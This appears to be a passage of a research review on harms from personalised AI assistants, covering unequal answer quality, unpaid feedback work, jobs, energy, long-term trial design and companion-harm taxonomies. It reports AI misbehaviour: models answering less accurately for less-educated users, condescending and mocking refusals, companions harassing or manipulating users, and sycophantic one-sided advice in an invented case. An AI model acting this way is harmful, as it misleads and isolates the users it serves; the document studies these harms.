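The same assistant can give some people better answers than others. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of different invented people and found that changing a person's attributes, such as education level or native language, changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Models did worst with simple sentences and words that expressed uncertainty. The models had no profile of the user, so this gap exists without personalisation.

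A user profile can widen gaps in access if it leads a model to give worse answers to people with little education or weak English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with either trait. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.61% without a biography. Some refusals were condescending, and in a few the model mocked the way the user supposedly spoke.

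These models are long out of date, and most of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model. But the mechanism that Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest could still affect newer models. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

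The way a model learns about someone's background can affect whether it answers, as well as what it advises. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 one-sentence answers from two open models. Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals. When the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English instead, the models almost never refused. Their answers were also slightly closer to a reference text, but more negative on subjects such as politics and religion. Only the instruction was in dialect, so the experiment does not show how well the models understand people who write entirely in dialect. It suggests that a memory entry recording someone's race could make the service worse when their ordinary writing would not.

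Real conversations produce smaller differences between groups. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked three open models questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics at the end of real chats. Even between the most different groups, at most two answers in 50 changed, and recommended salaries differed by no more than $883. But between individual chats, salaries differed by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier chat predicted the advice better than the user's background did, so someone who had discussed travel might get a different figure from someone who had discussed a job search.

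This kind of inequality is more arbitrary than discriminatory, but it still leaves some people with worse advice. The experiment used only one earlier conversation, and a year of stored memories might even out these arbitrary differences or make them permanent. All four studies also used only English, so they don't measure how much worse the service is for people who write in other languages.

Unequal quality is therefore an amplified harm in some models, though personalisation could also reduce it for people whose dialect the default serves badly.

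### The unpaid work of correcting a model

Users who rate an answer or explain what was wrong with it give the provider information that it would otherwise have to buy. Kirk and colleagues compare this to writing product reviews or flagging social media posts, which people often do willingly but which is still free labour for large companies. Implicit feedback requires less effort from users.

People who are poorly served by a model's default behaviour have more to correct. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and another study that found reward models often gave text in that dialect lower scores. Speakers of the dialect may have to rephrase requests or reject formal rewrites that a speaker of standard English would accept the first time.

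The size of the burden depends on how often people make corrections. Suppose someone sends ten requests a day, corrects one answer in ten and spends 20 seconds on each correction. Over a year, this takes

10 × 0.1 × 20 × 365 = 7,300 seconds,

or about two hours. Someone who has to correct three answers in ten spends about six hours.

Pew Research Center found that roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, which is about 68 million people if the country has 270 million adults. If each spent two hours a year giving feedback, they would do 136 million hours of unpaid work, equivalent to 68,000 people working 2,000 hours each. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Users in the WildChat dataset gave feedback more than twice as often as this estimate assumes, but they were talking to older models.

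Some of this time benefits the user directly, since a correction often produces a better answer straight away. The case for calling feedback unpaid work is stronger when a user gives a thumbs-up, which does not improve the current conversation, or when a company uses corrections to train a model for everyone.

Memory also creates some work. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to remove the fact from any files or connected apps. Suppose that looking after a memory takes five minutes a month, or an hour a year. For the person who spends six hours a year on corrections, memory saves four hours if it reduces them to one answer in ten. For the person who spends two hours, it has to prevent half the corrections to break even.

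Personalisation could reduce the total work of using a chatbot, especially for the people who now have to put in the most effort, provided that it works for them. If the chatbot's memory of them is repeatedly wrong, they have to correct the memory as well as the answers. People already have to correct standard chatbots, so this harm is not new. It is not known whether personalisation increases it, but providers could find out from their own logs.

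### Paid raters

When users supply the feedback, companies may need fewer paid raters. A paid rater can judge whether an explanation of loan interest is correct, but not whether a particular user would like it shorter, so training on individual preferences needs some data from users. User feedback is less suited to checking accuracy and safety, because users often can't spot an error. Meta, for instance, did not rely on heart reactions alone to train its assistant. User feedback may therefore replace routine comparisons but leave work for experts, although automated judges could take over some of the experts' work too. There seems to be no recent count of raters' jobs that would show whether user feedback has displaced them.

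### Does a model that learns a worker's job replace the worker?

Kirk and colleagues argue that personalised models, being more useful and efficient, increase the risk to jobs. They also list higher productivity as a benefit. These claims can both be true, because higher productivity can lead an employer either to hire fewer people or to take on more work.

A call centre makes this easy to see. The number of agents it needs is

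number of calls / calls handled by each agent.

*The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 support agents by 14%. With that gain, a support centre could handle the same number of calls with about 12% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.14). If an assistant that remembered each agent's cases raised the gain to a hypothetical 20%, the centre would need about 17% fewer agents. But if cheaper support also led customers to make 20% more calls, the centre would need as many agents as before.

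An employer could also use a profile of a worker's tasks without needing the worker. An assistant that has recorded how an experienced agent settles disputed refunds might pass that knowledge to a new agent on lower pay, or to a chatbot that answers customers directly. This threat to workers is more specific than the one from higher productivity, but it remains hypothetical.

Global call centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, having not done so in any quarter between 2009 and the start of that run. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

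Timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused job losses, since companies also cut jobs when business is slow. A comparison within middle-income countries is more persuasive. Call-centre employment there used to move with other office employment, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general slump would probably have affected both. Of the call-centre workers in these countries who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7–13%. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

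Rogelberg, by contrast, describes US companies still hiring abroad and overseas call-centre employment growing fast. Some offshore centres could grow while the global total falls if companies move work to cheaper countries as well as automating it. But this does not fully explain why Revelio Labs found stalled or declining employment in middle-income countries as a group.

Effects elsewhere may be hard to spot because companies can leave posts empty instead of dismissing people. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring in the US rather than raising unemployment. That would hurt people looking for a first job more than people who already have jobs.

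Surveys of workers show changes to tasks more clearly than changes to jobs. Epoch AI found that AI had replaced tasks for 27% of employed Americans who used it for work and created new ones for 21%. In a later survey, Epoch AI cautioned that replacing tasks does not necessarily mean replacing workers. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks usually done by another occupation. A marketer who can now write a simple program has a broader job, but the company may need fewer programmers.

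None of this evidence isolates the effect of personalisation. The call-centre figures don't distinguish between chatbots that keep detailed memories of each customer and chatbots that are identical for everyone. Job displacement is an old harm, and personalisation's effect on it has not been measured. A company could test this by giving some teams an assistant with a memory of each worker's tasks, some the same assistant with a colleague's memory, and others the same assistant without memory, then comparing output, pay and hiring over at least a year.

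### Energy for memory, histories and training

Personalisation uses extra energy in proportion to how much text a model has to process. Storing the text itself costs almost nothing.

The estimates below use assumed round numbers. The model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Processing a token takes about two calculations per weight, and training on one takes about six. The hardware does 500 billion calculations per joule, so processing takes 0.4 joules per token and training takes 1.2. Storage takes 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per terabyte per year. The user sends ten messages a day.

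| Use of energy | Amount assumed | kWh per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages and answers | 1,000 tokens each time | 0.4 |
| Storing a short profile | 5 kilobytes | 0.0000002 |
| Adding the profile to every message | 500 tokens each time | 0.2 |
| Reading a long history once a day to update a summary | 100,000 tokens each time | 4 |
| Reading the long history with every message | 100,000 tokens each time | 41 |
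| Training on the history once a month | Three passes over 100,000 tokens | 1.2 |
| Storing a full copy of the weights | 200 gigabytes | 8 |

The absolute figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the ratios between the processing rows depend mainly on the number of tokens. A short profile increases the energy used by an ordinary exchange by half, while reading the whole history every time multiplies it by about 100. Systems can avoid much of that increase by retrieving only the relevant parts of the history or by saving the results of earlier processing.

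The table shows low energy use for training because one person produces little text. Running the model afterwards uses more energy if each user has a full set of weights. Servers normally save energy by processing many people's requests together with the same weights, and they would lose most of that saving if each user's weights were different. Giving each user a small set of additional weights instead largely avoids the problem.

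A profile could save energy if it spared users follow-up questions. Under these assumptions, it would have to spare them one after about every second message, or less often if the follow-up made the model reread a long conversation. Reading the full history with every message could never save as much energy this way as it used. Personalisation can therefore increase the existing harm from energy use slightly or enormously, depending on the design. The fivefold saving that OpenAI reported was in computing power, not energy, but it suggests that providers have a financial reason to choose the cheaper designs. They may then use the savings to provide larger memories or serve more users.

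## How long-term effects on users are measured

The long-term effect of an assistant's memory on its user is hard to measure, because people change slowly and for many reasons besides their assistant.

### Ten remarks in one chat or over ten weeks

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests must take account of time. It gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times, who may only be curious about the subject if every mention comes in one conversation, but may have a lasting and more dangerous problem if the mentions are spread over ten weekly conversations. Both cases involve about the same amount of text, and language models often fail to work out how much time has passed even when they have the dates.

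A test of single answers would miss a pattern in a user's weekly remarks, because each remark on its own might call for only a kind reply. An assistant without memory would miss it too, since it treats each remark as the first. Memory could therefore help detect some harms, though it may also make them worse.

Answers that are acceptable individually can also do harm together. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and plausible, but together they make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. A longer transcript would help researchers notice this, but it would not show what the user's friends said or what else was happening in the user's life, so researchers have to study the user too.

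### Trials, field studies and simulations

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Assign people to different versions of a chatbot | Whether the difference between versions changed people | People drop out, behave differently when watched, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
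| Field study | Follow people who use chatbots for their own reasons, through surveys or chat logs | How common a pattern is and how it develops in ordinary life | Other events may explain the changes, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Have a language model play the user | How a chatbot responds in situations too dangerous to create for real people | Long simulations become unrealistic, characters become stereotypes, and harms missing from the training data do not appear |

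A trial proves only the effects of what the researchers assigned. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants' average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, but the heavy users chose to use it that much, so the trial does not prove what effects heavy use has.

An early version of the paper, from March 2025, shows how this can distort even the randomised comparison of voice and text. It reported that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. But voice itself increased that time, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 5.56 or 6.16, depending on the voice. A voice user and a text user who both talked for five minutes may therefore be different kinds of people, so the adjustment partly undoes the random assignment. The updated version found no significant effect of voice. Researchers could study the effects of heavy use by randomly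 assigning daily limits, which are easier to justify than pushing people to use a chatbot more.

Trials also need a group that carries on as normal, because without one, researchers might attribute any rise in dependence to the assigned use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people assigned to use AI reported an 18.35% rise in withdrawal symptoms, while people who kept to their usual habits reported an 18.33% rise in a different sign of dependence, failing to cut down.

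Field studies avoid the artificial schedule of a trial, but they make it harder to establish what causes a change in users. Someone who loses a job may become lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more, even if neither change causes the other. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, which narrows the possible explanations but doesn't rule out a common cause.

Simulations provide the least evidence about effects on people, though they are useful for testing models. *SimAI* (2026) uses simulated patients, based on published case reports, to provoke harmful replies such as validating delusions. This can reveal a dangerous reply before a real patient receives it. But if researchers ask the simulated patient whether it feels worse, the answer is only another model's prediction of how a person would respond.

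### Scales for loneliness, well-being and dependence

Most trials measure their outcomes with questionnaires.

| Outcome | Scale | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA-8, eight questions | Feeling lonely or isolated |
| Social connection | Lubben-6, six questions | Contact with and support from family and friends |
| Well-being | WHO-5, five questions | Mood, energy and interest in daily life |
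| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-GAD-4, four questions | Recent symptoms |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 questions | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning |
| Dependence | AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, eight questions | Excessive trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty managing without it |
| Dependence | Conversational AI Dependence Scale, 20 questions | Loss of control, withdrawal, use to change one's mood, negative effects |

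Kirk and colleagues used the four general scales in their UK trial but, because the answers overlapped so much, combined all 23 questions into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

The dependence scales are newer and less settled. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven, each supported by only a few studies. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, found that most studies in this area survey people only once, and that some use scales for other kinds of dependence without adapting them. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses five questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from theories of problematic internet use but added interviews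 about chatbots.

The eight-question dependence scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, so a high score is not a diagnosis. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats the scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

Averages can hide the people at most risk. After a week, participants in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. A small rise in that average could mean that everyone became slightly more dependent or that a few became much more so. Researchers should therefore also report how many people passed a threshold chosen in advance.

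The choice of measure can reverse the apparent direction of cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when the study used a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Both measures could miss a loss of social skill, which *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) warns could occur before anyone feels lonely.

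### Inferring a person's state from their messages

Questionnaires are intrusive, so researchers would like to use models to estimate loneliness or dependence from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues think this could help but describe current estimates as weak approximations that may not carry over to other settings. People do not always mention how they feel, and the signs models use may reflect Western habits of expression.

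Personalisation can change how much people say, which complicates measures based on their messages. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal disclosures in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot had a memory, although participants did not report disclosing more. If a program estimated loneliness by counting lonely remarks, its estimate might rise because memory had made people more talkative, even if they were no lonelier.

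Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using such estimates as rewards in training. This could have the same flaw as thumbs-up ratings. A model rewarded when users write cheerful messages might learn to steer them away from mentioning their problems, which would raise the score without making them feel any better.

### A trial that would isolate personalisation

The missing trial would apply the sorting rule's three conditions to people instead of single answers. Everyone would use the same model, with the same conversational style. One group's assistant would have a memory of its own user, a second group's would have no memory, and a third group's would have a mismatched or generic profile.

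None of the main trials has included that third group, and most did not vary memory at all.

| Trial | Length | Varied memory or profile? | Group without a chatbot? | Follow-up after use stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes | No | Only for people who had a single session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Yes | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | No | Yes | No |
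| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | No | No | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | No | Yes, word games | Yes, after four weeks |

Akbulut and colleagues came close to the ideal design, but their personalised chatbots also had instructions on how to tailor their answers. After the first session, people in the memory group were 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow the advice than people in the group without personalisation. The memory was still empty at that point, so the researchers suspect that the instructions caused the difference. A better-controlled trial would give every chatbot the same instructions and change only the contents of its memory.

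A trial of personalisation has to keep the chatbot's manner constant across groups, because people mistake warmth for personal knowledge. This would miss the effect of adapting warmth to each user, so a further group could use an assistant that does so.

Researchers should keep measuring for some months after people stop using the assistant, to see whether they seek it out again and whether any loss of contact with friends reverses. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion chatbot.

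### Is it ethical to give someone the wrong profile?

A mismatched profile does little harm in a test without real users, but it could be dangerous in a trial. If Marta asks about a painkiller and her assistant has a stranger's medical history, it may recommend something she shouldn't take. If the profile belongs to another participant, the assistant may also reveal that person's private details to her.

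Telling Marta that her profile is wrong would protect her but make her distrust every answer. Researchers could instead warn all participants that the assistant may have false information about them, then explain afterwards who had which profile. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to end a conversation and report harm, but this does not help someone who cannot tell that the advice is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues explained their study even to those who dropped out and let people have their data deleted.

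People given a stranger's profile would also notice many of the errors. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) studied a stress-management chatbot whose memory drew on data from a wearable ring. One participant complained that the chatbot described their sleep as bad when they had slept well and the ring had given a high score. In a trial that used strangers' profiles, mistakes like this could happen every day, and the trial would end up measuring participants' irritation with them.

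For a long trial, a generic profile is a better choice than a profile of someone else. It could be as long as a real profile but contain only statements that are true of almost everyone, such as a preference for clear answers. This would not show the effect of detailed facts about the wrong person, but researchers can study that with simulated users. Even with generic profiles, researchers should keep medical, legal and financial decisions out of the assigned conversations and refer anyone who raises them to a suitable service.

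### How many people would it need?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. The true difference has to be about 2.8 times as large as this, so

n = 2 × (2.8/d)².

To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group at the end. On the loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, a difference of this size is equivalent to six in ten people changing one of their eight answers by one step. This would hardly matter to one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

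Existing trials could easily miss small long-term effects on users. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and finished with about 330 people per group. A simple comparison of two groups that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

Dropout raises the number further. In the year-long Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues kept 37% of their participants. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit

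1,570 / 0.37 ≈ 4,200 people per group,

or about 12,700 for three groups. Recruiting more people would restore the precision but not remove the bias, because the people who returned differed from those who did not.

These numbers may be too pessimistic. Of the roughly 480 people in the survey who still used the recruitment website a year later, 439 (about 92%) answered again. A trial that kept its own contact details for participants could probably retain far more than 37%. But a year of regular conversations takes more effort than answering two surveys, and Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of their chatbot users in three weeks.

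Measuring people at the start and adjusting for that score also reduces the number of people a trial needs. If first and last scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough. The correlation is likely to be weaker in a longer trial, which would make the reduction smaller.

### Why most trials last only weeks

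Cost is one obstacle to measuring long-term effects. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 4,710 people (three groups of 1,570) for one hour a week would cost about £2.9 million over a year, excluding bonuses and the cost of running the model.

Models also change so fast that a year-long trial of a fixed version would probably end after most people had stopped using it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a fixed November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT during that time. Kirk and colleagues had full control of an open model, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

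In studies of live products, researchers may not know whether the product changed during the study. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation between their two surveys. If users' well-being fell, the cause might have been a year of use or an update during that year.

Random assignment within a live product would largely solve the problem of the model changing during a study. If users with and without memory receive each new model on the same day, the comparison remains fair. The result would be the average effect of memory across several versions, which is probably more useful than its effect on one obsolete model.

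### What access to providers' data would allow

Only the providers can easily run such a trial. If OpenAI had randomly chosen which paying users got its new memory system first, it could have compared them with those still waiting until everyone had it. Delaying a feature for some people is much easier to defend than giving them a false profile.

A provider's logs would show how often and at what hours people use the assistant, and whether they return to it after a break. They would also include the heavy users who tend to drop out of surveys. But logs contain little about life outside the chat, so researchers would still need some users to agree to answer questionnaires and have their answers linked to their logs.

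Outside researchers mostly depend on users who donate their chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, but only 244 of them donated conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. People with the most sensitive chats may be the least willing to share them.

Access to full logs would reduce this bias but create a serious privacy risk, since the chats contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting participants change their permissions during a study and using local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise hides individuals but makes rare harms harder to detect. Approved researchers might study rare harms more safely by running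 their analyses on the provider's computers and taking away only the totals.

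## How the published taxonomies differ

Researchers with full access to a company's logs would still have to decide what to look for, and the published taxonomies differ on this. Kirk and colleagues sort harms by whether they fall on individuals or on society. Others classify what a chatbot says, how it is designed, how its users behave, or whose interests it serves. Two teams using different taxonomies could therefore agree on what happened in the same conversations and still report very different amounts of harm.

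### A quarrel that the assistant remembers

An invented case illustrates the differences. In March, Marta tells her assistant that her sister missed their mother's birthday dinner and that the two of them shouted at each other. The assistant suggests that her sister may have had a reason, but the memory system stores only "Sister missed mother's birthday. Marta feels let down." In May her sister invites her to lunch, and Marta asks the assistant whether to go. It brings up the birthday, tells her her sister keeps letting her down, and says she has every right to stay at home. Marta replies, "You understand me better than she does." She stays at home, and by the summer she has stopped ringing her sister after bad shifts and talks to the assistant instead.

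The case has four parts: a stored memory, a one-sided answer, a change in Marta's habits, and a weaker relationship with her sister.

### What a chatbot does and what it is like

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, classified the behaviour of Replika, a companion chatbot. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users had posted on a Reddit forum between 2017 and March 2023. They first tried categories from existing lists of AI harms, but these mostly described outcomes, such as financial loss, and did not cover behaviour such as a companion telling its user it had cheated on them. The researchers therefore classified behaviours instead, and borrowed some categories from research on human relationships.

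| Group | Behaviours | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial acts, physical aggression | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading claims | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Insults, biased opinions | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging or making light of either | 7.4% |
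| Privacy violations | Spying on people, or implying it | 4.1% |

One taxonomy classifies the chatbot's role as well as the kind of harm. If the chatbot starts the harmful behaviour, it is a perpetrator when it carries out the behaviour itself and an instigator when it encourages the user to. If the user starts it, the chatbot is a facilitator when it helps or joins in, and an enabler when it approves or fails to object.

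Two researchers could apply the behaviour categories fairly consistently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.67 for every category. Kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o then coded most of the excerpts, after reaching a kappa of 0.66 against the human coding of a random sample of 2,000. But people had found harm in 22.7% of that sample, while the rate in the remaining excerpts was about 30%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more broadly than the people did. Users had also chosen which conversations to post, so the figures do not show how often Replika behaves like this.

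Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, classify lasting traits instead of single replies. Some of their 18 traits, such as sycophancy, would show up in a transcript, but others would not, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship or the risk that the company shuts the product down. They gathered traits from reported incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and kept those they themselves found plausibly harmful.

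Knox and colleagues link four of the traits to possible causes and possible harms. For example, a companion may be possessive because its developer trained it to keep people talking, because its training data is full of jealous lovers, or because the user picked a possessive character. The user might then see less of their friends. Knowing the cause matters because changing the training target will not help a user who chose a possessive character. Knox and colleagues stress that these links are hypotheses, and they did not test whether other people would assign the same traits to the same product.

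Under their definition, a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The sorting rule set out earlier is similar, but it compares an assistant with the same assistant lacking the user's data.

### Signs of over-reliance and the harm that may follow

*From Reliance to Overreliance* introduced the Taxonomy of Relational Risks in 2026. The taxonomy concentrates on the user, and lists 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and, separately, 35 harms. Emotional over-reliance here means reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, which is closer to dependence than to accepting an answer without checking it. The behaviours include confiding private problems, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, letting it judge one's feelings, and saying that nobody else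 understands. The harms range from distress to isolation and divorce.

After removing conversations that were purely role-play, five of the researchers coded 114 that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the 14 signs of over-reliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%). At most one in six conversations with a sign of over-reliance therefore also showed harm, so a company that treated every sign as harm would intervene in many conversations without observable harm. Many of the signs are also mild. In 58 of the 72 conversations, users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which includes expressing affection for it.

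A stronger reason to keep the two lists apart is that researchers cannot find out which behaviours lead to harm if they define those behaviours as harmful from the start. The taxonomy does not fully separate them, since it lists "emotional dependence" as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, and both cover relying on the chatbot for support. Dependency was the second most common harm, with 19 of 117 instances, so some of the overlap between behaviours and harms probably comes from counting the same reliance twice.

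The harm figure could also be too high because the coders counted negative emotions that arose from a conversation, including some that may have been useful. One woman realised, after talking to her chatbot, that she should not have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. The coders counted her discomfort, though it may have helped her relationship. A sycophantic chatbot could have spared her that discomfort and scored better on this measure.

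But the figure could be too low, because a transcript contains only what people choose to mention. Half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates also had histories spanning no more than a few hours, which leaves little time for a friendship to suffer. People who donate intimate chats may also differ from those who don't. The study cannot show that the signs caused the harms, or even that the signs came first.

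### Can people and models apply the codes?

The five coders agreed reasonably well. Their median Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows for varying numbers of coders) was 0.76 across the 36 codes for which the researchers could calculate it. The other 13 codes were all harms that never appeared in the final data, so it is not known whether coders could apply them consistently.

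The researchers also asked three open models to detect the 14 behaviours. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one set-up met the study's standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. The models failed on the two rarest behaviours, which are arguably among the most worrying on the list: saying that the chatbot had replaced the need for other people (five instances) and being unable to stop using it (one instance).

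Even the successful detectors might raise many false alarms in a real product. One in five messages in the test sets showed the behaviour in question, whereas in the full data, users deferred to the chatbot's judgement in only 87 of 12,726 messages, or 0.7%. Suppose a detector finds 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the test set, the share of its alarms that are correct would be

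(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 82%.

If 0.7% of messages showed the behaviour, about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct. This might be good enough for choosing conversations to review, but not for interrupting someone who is confiding in a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* recommends stronger evidence for more intrusive interventions, and warns that monitoring people for signs of dependence could become surveillance.

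### Whose interests the assistant serves

All three taxonomies of companions focus on a chatbot and its user, which makes it easy to overlook the company. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. In this account, an assistant is misaligned if it favours any party too much, including itself (Axios, *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*, 2024).

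The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), lists 20 risks from the report. Five concern alignment, safety and misuse, eight concern the relationship between assistant and user, and seven concern society. The categories come from thinking ahead about a technology that was just arriving, not from coded conversations. Readers could easily disagree about when an assistant favours someone too much.

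The approach is still useful for personalisation, because a company may gain when users return to an assistant that agrees with them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reports that later work by Gabriel and Keeling describes assistants that serve developers at users' expense, a problem that standard accounts of alignment tend to omit. The paper proposes that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as a trustee owes them to a beneficiary.

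### Coding the quarrel

| Taxonomy | Likely codes for Marta's case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Bias reinforcement; dependency | Her sister, who is neither the user nor society as a whole |
| Zhang and colleagues | Possibly misinformation, with the assistant as enabler or instigator | The change in Marta's habits |
| Knox and colleagues | Sycophancy, leading to poorer human relationships | Whether the harm has happened |
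| *From Reliance to Overreliance* | Confiding, trust, deference and a claim that the assistant is special; perhaps dependency | The assistant's one-sided answer |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Misalignment with the user's interests; emotional dependence; a relationship without friction | Which answer or stored entry was at fault |

Zhang and colleagues' categories fit this case least well. The assistant never insults or threatens Marta, and a coder who saw only the exchange in May might find no harm in it. The researchers discuss chatbots that uncritically affirm their users, but they have no separate category for this behaviour. The assistant's role is also unclear. Marta started the quarrel in March, which would make the assistant an enabler, but the assistant brought it up again in May, which would make it an instigator. Memory makes it harder to tell who started something, because the assistant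 can return to a subject the user had dropped.

Knox and colleagues list memory as a trait, but they worry that a companion's memory may be too exact, which would make the relationship unequal. Marta's problem is that her assistant stored her complaint but not its own reply.

Coders using the Taxonomy of Relational Risks would notice Marta's remark that the assistant understands her better, but they would learn about the missed lunch only if she mentioned it. Gabriel and colleagues' approach involves asking whether the company profits from her new habit, which no one could determine from a transcript.

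None of the five taxonomies has a code for storing only one side of a conversation, although that is the part of the case a developer could most easily fix. A more useful record would separate the data the system used, the answer it gave, what Marta did next, and what happened to her and her sister. Researchers could then count one-sided answers even when no harm followed, and look for harm even when the user showed no sign of dependence.

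### Which risks the taxonomies cover

*The AI Risk Repository* from MIT (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check for gaps. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. In the table below, "yes" means a taxonomy has a category for the risk, and "partly" means the risk comes up under another heading or only in discussion.

| Taxonomy | Sycophancy | Dependence | Privacy | Polarisation | Labour | Access |
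|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knox and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Mostly set aside | Partly | No | Partly |
| *From Reliance to Overreliance* | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Slattery and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

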